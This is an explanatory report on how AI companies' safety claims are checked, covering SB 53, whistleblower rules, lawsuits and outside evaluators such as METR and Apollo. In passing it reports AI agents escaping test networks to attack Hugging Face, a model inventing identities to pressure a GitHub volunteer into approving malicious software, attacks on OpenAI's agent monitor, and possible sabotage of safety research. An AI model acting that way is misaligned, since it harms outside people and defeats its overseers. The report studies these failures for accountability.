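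Arnold and Llerena identify a further incentive for companies to do less risk assessment. If a company must report the results of its assessments, but nobody sets a minimum standard for them, it can avoid awkward reports by doing fewer assessments. SB 53 offers some protection against this, since a large developer must describe in its framework how it assesses risks from internal use, and then follow that description. If the description commits the developer to little, the protection is weak.

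Redactions are easier to defend, since details of a company's security could help a thief. SB 53 allows companies to redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe and justify what it removed as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects security or hides something embarrassing, but an investigator could later check the full version.

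Courts are slow compared with AI development. The investors in the Cruise case waited about 15 months just to learn that part of their suit could continue, and OpenAI launched at least three models in September 2026. By the time a judge rules on a false system card, the company may have withdrawn the model. The state may also lack staff who can interpret the evidence. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

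Supporters of this kind of law mostly accept that it is incomplete. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of SB 53, argues that governments risk locking in bad rules if they write detailed ones too early, and risk acting too late if they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence so that legislators can decide what to require next. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

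The July attack partly supports their case. If legislators had written a technical standard for test networks in 2025, they might well have missed the flaw that OpenAI's agents used, because OpenAI missed it too. A duty to report the earlier escapes would have been more useful, and California can add a reporting duty without redesigning the law.

A legal minimum also helps honest companies. When safety documents were voluntary, a developer that described an incident in detail drew more criticism than one that kept quiet. If every developer has to publish, the quiet one loses that advantage. The good-faith exception is also meant to protect honest disclosure, since engineers would disclose less about uncertain risks if every wrong estimate could lead to a fine.

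### Which employees can speak up

An employee may know that a published statement is false years before a court could establish it. SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting certain dangers, or punish them for doing so. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate the problem.

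The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The belief does not have to be correct. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons. Courts can block a dismissal while the case continues and can order the company to pay the legal fees of an employee who wins.

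Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. They must send monthly updates on the investigation to the employee who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. An officer or director accused in a report does not automatically receive it.

*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Earlier drafts had also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Coworkers who discover the same problem may now have different rights. If a security engineer responsible for containing test agents found that someone had disconnected a monitoring system, she would probably be covered. A product designer who found the same problem probably would not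 be, and neither would a contractor hired to maintain the monitor.

The designer still has some protection. An older California law, which SB 53 leaves in place, protects employees in general when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. If disconnecting the monitor breaches the company's published framework, she can report that. If it is dangerous but legal, her protection is much weaker. SB 53's narrow definition therefore matters most in cases the rules do not cover.

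SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists. It makes sense to send some information to officials first, because a leaked description of a security flaw could help attackers. But officials may do nothing, and much of what the public knows about broken safety promises came from people who spoke publicly or to the press.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Before SB 53, some OpenAI employees had signed away much of their freedom to criticise the company. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to disparage OpenAI. The agreement also forbade them to mention the promise. The public could therefore have assumed that someone who had left over a safety dispute had no complaint.

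Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. *Vox* then published company documents that bore his signature and contained similar terms. An executive can sign a document without reading every clause, so this did not prove he had lied. OpenAI removed the terms from its exit papers and released most former employees from them. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to do so.

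SB 53 now bars contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities it names. But it does not mention former employees or forbid promises not to criticise the company in public. A version of the 2024 agreement that allowed reports to the attorney general might be lawful under SB 53, although other laws could still apply. A departing safety researcher's public silence is therefore weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

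Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors nationwide, whatever their role, who report dangers to public safety, even if the company has broken no law. It would also bar employers from making workers waive these protections. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

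### What lawsuits bring into the open

A lawsuit can expose what a company's leaders wrote in private. In a process called discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question witnesses under oath. Without *Musk v. OpenAI*, the public would probably never have seen Brockman's note about whether a commitment to the nonprofit would be a lie.

Such evidence can be useful even when the person who obtained it loses. Teri Olle cited the case when she asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI over its nonprofit. In a statement published by the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group in a coalition that monitors OpenAI, she said the case had uncovered new evidence of "blatant disregard" for the company's nonprofit status. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so it made no finding on that claim. But Bonta can read the documents himself, and the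 deadline Musk missed need not stop him from reviewing his own agreement.

Courts can also examine questions that a company has asked researchers to avoid. Mission Local reports that the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had handled the incident. If California's suit reaches discovery, the state can demand documents on both subjects, and a judge can order OpenAI to produce them.

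Musk's case also shows that discovery is poorly suited to checking a safety claim before people rely on it. Brockman wrote his note in 2017, and the public first saw it about eight years later. The parties look for documents that help them win, which may have little to do with safety, and a judge can keep sensitive ones sealed. A settlement can end the search before anything important comes out.

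Executives who have watched a rival's lawyer read private notes aloud in court may write fewer notes. If they discuss a failed safety test only by telephone, there will be little evidence for a whistleblower to disclose or a court to examine. SB 53 requires companies to keep full copies of the documents they redact, but it does not require them to keep records of such conversations.

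## Independent evaluators and auditors

Independent evaluators are outside bodies that test an AI company's models or check its safety practices, then report what they find. They can look much earlier than courts, which usually see a company's internal messages years after the public had to decide whether to believe its safety claims. Most Americans want AI companies to meet independent standards, and California requires large developers to disclose how involved outside evaluators were in their risk assessments. But a company can truthfully say that outsiders evaluated its model whether they spent a few days typing questions into it or several months working in the company's offices.

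### Testing, reviewing and auditing

Evaluators test a model by giving it tasks and recording what it does. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. A test can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but it is weaker evidence that a model can't, because someone else might find a way to make the model do more. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, pointed out in October that the software built around a model can let a weak model outperform a stronger one, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. An evaluator who tests only the model may therefore underestimate the agent that customers use. Newer models are also harder to monitor, so passing a test proves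 less than it used to.

Independent reviewers of a risk report judge whether the evidence supports the company's argument that its models are safe enough. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Its evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found the survey too small and its questions too crude to show much, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic could have truthfully announced that METR agreed with its conclusion without mentioning the most important finding, which was METR's doubt about the report's evidence.

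Reviewers depend on what the company shows them. For an earlier review, Anthropic gave METR five passages cut from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its first such review, in October 2025, METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR's judgement would rely on, but could not publish the answers. Such a checklist makes a company commit to specific claims but does not verify them.

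An auditor checks whether a company does what it says, and needs the company's records more than access to its models. To check a claim of constant oversight, an auditor could pick 20 nights at random and see how long a human took to respond to each alert. Recently, an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This kind of attack tests whether the system can raise an alert, but an auditor would still have to check whether anyone responds.

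The table shows how far each kind of check can confirm the five kinds of safety claim.

| What the claim is about | Testing the model | Reviewing the risk report | Auditing conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product | Yes, for the version tested | Partly | Can confirm that customers get the version tested |
| Internal practice | Only if evaluators attack the safeguard itself | As far as the company shares its evidence | Yes |
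| Future conduct | No | Can judge whether the plan is adequate | Only when the time comes |
| The size of a risk | Supplies some of the evidence | Can judge the argument but not settle the number | No |
| Compliance with the company's own rules | Only if the rule sets a test score, as xAI's did | Sometimes | Yes |

Most published evaluations are tests or reviews, while most of the disputes over OpenAI's conduct concern internal practice and compliance, which need an audit.

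### METR's desks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, much like an employee's, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions.

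The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR employees received company computers, desks, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information, such as customers' data, legally privileged documents and the internal design of its models. It worries that the design could leak because evaluators also work with its competitors, but it can approve an exception if the design matters to a risk. The six work under an enforceable contract and are walled off from the rest of METR. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to an alignment colleague.

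Anthropic has no veto over what the METR team publishes. It can demand that the team remove information in categories set beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have narrower access and mostly need the company's approval to publish.

However, Anthropic decides whether information falls into one of the categories. Suppose METR discovered that a monitor had been switched off for nine days. Anthropic could not stop METR from reporting a serious failure of monitoring, but it might remove the details by classing them as confidential intellectual property. METR could then write that Anthropic had removed important evidence and say how strongly it disagreed with the decision, but it could not tell readers what the evidence was.

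A month before these terms came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access at will, and the two organisations are too close. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to stand aside.

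Money is a smaller problem than access. METR is funded by donations, takes no payment from AI companies, and refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, although it accepts a lot of free use of the companies' models. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could withstand losing a company's goodwill financially, but it could not easily replace its access to that company's models. An evaluator with no other way to study Anthropic's unreleased models has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic even if Anthropic pays it nothing.

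Anthropic compares METR's access to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The two are comparable in what they can see, but Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners. Gyges is right about this difference, though it is a reason to give evaluators legal powers rather than to exclude them until they have those powers.

### What METR has published since

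Five days after the announcement, METR published a review begun under older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic removed nothing and that its comments did not change the reviewers' conclusions.

METR's review was critical. Anthropic's August report had concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. METR agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. According to 春夏冬, the reviewers also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. After reading the unpublished version, they thought that two ways models might sabotage safety research were more likely, and the monitoring weaker, than the public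 version suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the passages it had cut. Anthropic could have blocked the review but allowed these criticisms to be published, which is better evidence of good faith than the veto-free terms it had announced that week.

On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The report begins by disclosing that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" and had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

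That right is much broader than the fixed categories in the October announcement, possibly because METR had started the work in August. But the announcement gave readers reason to expect narrow redactions, and the largest assessment METR has published since had very broad ones.

Anthropic's defence is that the missing material could speed up other developers. This may well be true, and a company that thinks AI is advancing too fast has a reason beyond profit to keep such material secret. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the material anyway. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

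Two versions of Anthropic's August risk report show why an insider's view is still useful. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

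The public sentence was probably true and would have been hard to challenge in court, but it gave readers the impression of a comfortable margin that the company's figures did not support. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Nobody outside the company could have made that criticism without seeing the private report.

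### OpenAI's narrower agreements

After Amodei made his promise in September, Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because each group gets only the access that OpenAI thinks its project needs.

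Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the most fully described. Six Apollo staff will work inside the company for four months and test four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that models have not tried to do so in internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge.

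One potentially important condition limits what Apollo can publish about OpenAI. If an engineer informally tells Apollo that a monitor missed something serious, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and engineers' mistakes. But employees are often the first to know where the problems are, and a company can decline to confirm a claim that is true but embarrassing.

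METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work. That may be very useful to OpenAI, but the public should not count it as an outside check.

### Google DeepMind and the government institutes

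Google DeepMind's best-documented arrangement with METR was lighter. Google joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in a trial described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR tested models the companies shared, studied information they supplied, and assessed whether the companies' internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity to run without human knowledge or permission. It designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals instead of at each model launch. That schedule suits the danger better, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. But a company has more control over what an evaluator learns when it supplies the information than when it lets the evaluator work on site with access to its systems.

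Britain's AI Security Institute and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models, often before release. Taxpayers fund them, so they don't depend on the companies for money, and they can handle secrets that a company might not trust to a nonprofit. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

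Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model, so they too rely on the companies' consent. Governments also have their own interests, such as attracting AI investment, and officials may hesitate to embarrass a company whose cooperation they need for the next test. The British institute also helps fund METR, so favourable verdicts from both are not fully independent of each other.

A test environment run by a government body is not necessarily sealed. Anthropic says that during a test by the British institute, its Claude Mythos 5 model invented identities to pressure a real volunteer on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, into approving malicious software. According to Bot Mutiny, the institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

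### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists the accord's four layers as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary and "morally binding", meaning companies face no penalty for ignoring it. Trump also plans a ten-member board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

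Anthropic describes the pledge as a promise by companies to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". Because of the "or", a company could keep a promise in those words by letting an outside group test one model for a week, without anyone checking whether the company follows its own rules. Anthropic's phrase also doesn't specify what the outsiders must see or whether they can publish. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves".

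OpenAI presents its November agreements as keeping this pledge, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. If they do, a weak promise replaced a stronger one, since Altman had offered employee-like access two weeks before the accord.

### What a full audit would open

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper that called for outside auditors, proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

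At the lowest of the four audit levels, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. The company must give them access to its models and some unpublished test results. At the second level, auditors also examine the organisation, so the company must let them read internal documents and question staff. At the upper two levels, auditors must be able to detect a company that is trying to deceive them. They would need to collect evidence directly from the company's systems, and at the highest level they would monitor continuously. The paper recommends the lowest level for frontier developers in general and, soon, the second level for the most advanced of them. The upper two levels need methods that nobody has developed yet.

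Access to the model itself also comes in levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send questions and read the answers, which may be enough for a small update to a familiar model. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's inner workings or retrain it a little. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the weights and look for knowledge or aims that the model does not show in its answers. Each higher level also requires the company to share more documents, because weights are hard to interpret without knowing how the company trained them.

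METR's access to Anthropic is well above the lowest level, because METR's staff can see the company at work. It falls short of the top two levels because Anthropic controls the systems METR gets its evidence from and could in principle show METR a cleaned-up version of that evidence. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done so.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies rarely make safety claims structured enough for anyone to verify, and that scientists have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. Accountants, by contrast, can check a balance sheet because their profession agreed long ago on what it should contain.

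The objection is strong for claims about the size of a risk but much weaker for claims about a company's practices. An auditor doesn't need a science of AI motives to find out whether a monitor was running on July 12. Apollo's project also partly answers the objection, because OpenAI's four claims are specific enough to be proved false.

### When the company pays the auditor

Accountants, safety inspectors and ship surveyors all have a conflict of interest, because the company they assess usually chooses them, pays them and can hire someone more lenient the next year. A company can also get a clean report without lying by narrowing the question, for example by asking the auditor only whether a safety policy exists and not whether anyone follows it.

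A recent dispute in the software business shows how unclear responsibility for an audit can become. In March 2026 an anonymous post accused Delve, an American start-up that uses AI to help companies obtain security and privacy certificates, of giving customers fabricated evidence and steering them to audit firms that approved it without proper checks. Delve called the post misleading. It said that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the compliance reports, and that customers can choose their own auditors. It also said that it gave customers templates, not ready-made evidence.

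Even on Delve's account, this kind of certificate depends on the auditor checking more than the paperwork the client prepared with a supplier's help, and a customer who reads "certified" can't tell whether the auditor did.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system.

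Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution. Independent engineers who measured the same plants found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. They had already known how to measure pollution, and they reported it accurately once they had a financial reason to. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest plants.

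The trial changed several things more or less together, so it can't show how much each contributed. AI companies are also harder to audit than chimneys, which a second engineer can measure again a few days later. Few groups have the skill to assess a frontier model, which makes it difficult to assign evaluators at random, and a second evaluator would need the same privileged access as the first.

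Some of the reforms would carry over, though. Anthropic says that evaluators' money should eventually come from a pooled fund, much like Gujarat's central fund, or from government. Neither exists, so Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work, while METR uses its own money. Anthropic set a target of December 15 for proposing how governments could support evaluators. A government institute could also do spot checks by repeating a random tenth of an evaluator's tests or rereading a sample of the logs behind the evaluator's conclusions.

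### Five questions about one evaluation

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is a good one to try a checklist on because METR disclosed so much about how it worked. Most of these details come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment.

| Question | Answer for METR's November assessment |
|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | Anthropic, which decides whom to admit. METR could have refused. |
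| Who paid? | METR's donors. Anthropic paid nothing but supplied free use of its models. |
| What did the evaluator see? | Internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI, and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks. |
| Who could block publication? | Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and removed most of the best evidence. METR could say so. |
| What was left untested? | How Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. |

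The answer about payment is reassuring, but the answer about choice is less so. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague with no conflict of interest reviewed that person's work, which is about as much as a small organisation can do. METR also admitted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Volunteering such weaknesses makes an evaluator easier to believe, but it doesn't remove them.

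METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people evaluating Anthropic for 11 weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR found that the company's research was moving twice as fast as before. The team could not have checked everything and would have had to accept many of Anthropic's figures as given.

The redactions weaken the reader's confidence most. A reader who trusts METR can reasonably accept its estimate, since METR saw the evidence and has criticised Anthropic before, but a reader who doesn't can check very little. Anthropic's agreement with the result adds only a little support. The finding is awkward for Anthropic because it urges the industry to slow down, but it was also flattering when the company was about to sell shares.

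METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The same kind of check at OpenAI could have settled whether the company was keeping its 2023 pledge to devote computing power to safety research.
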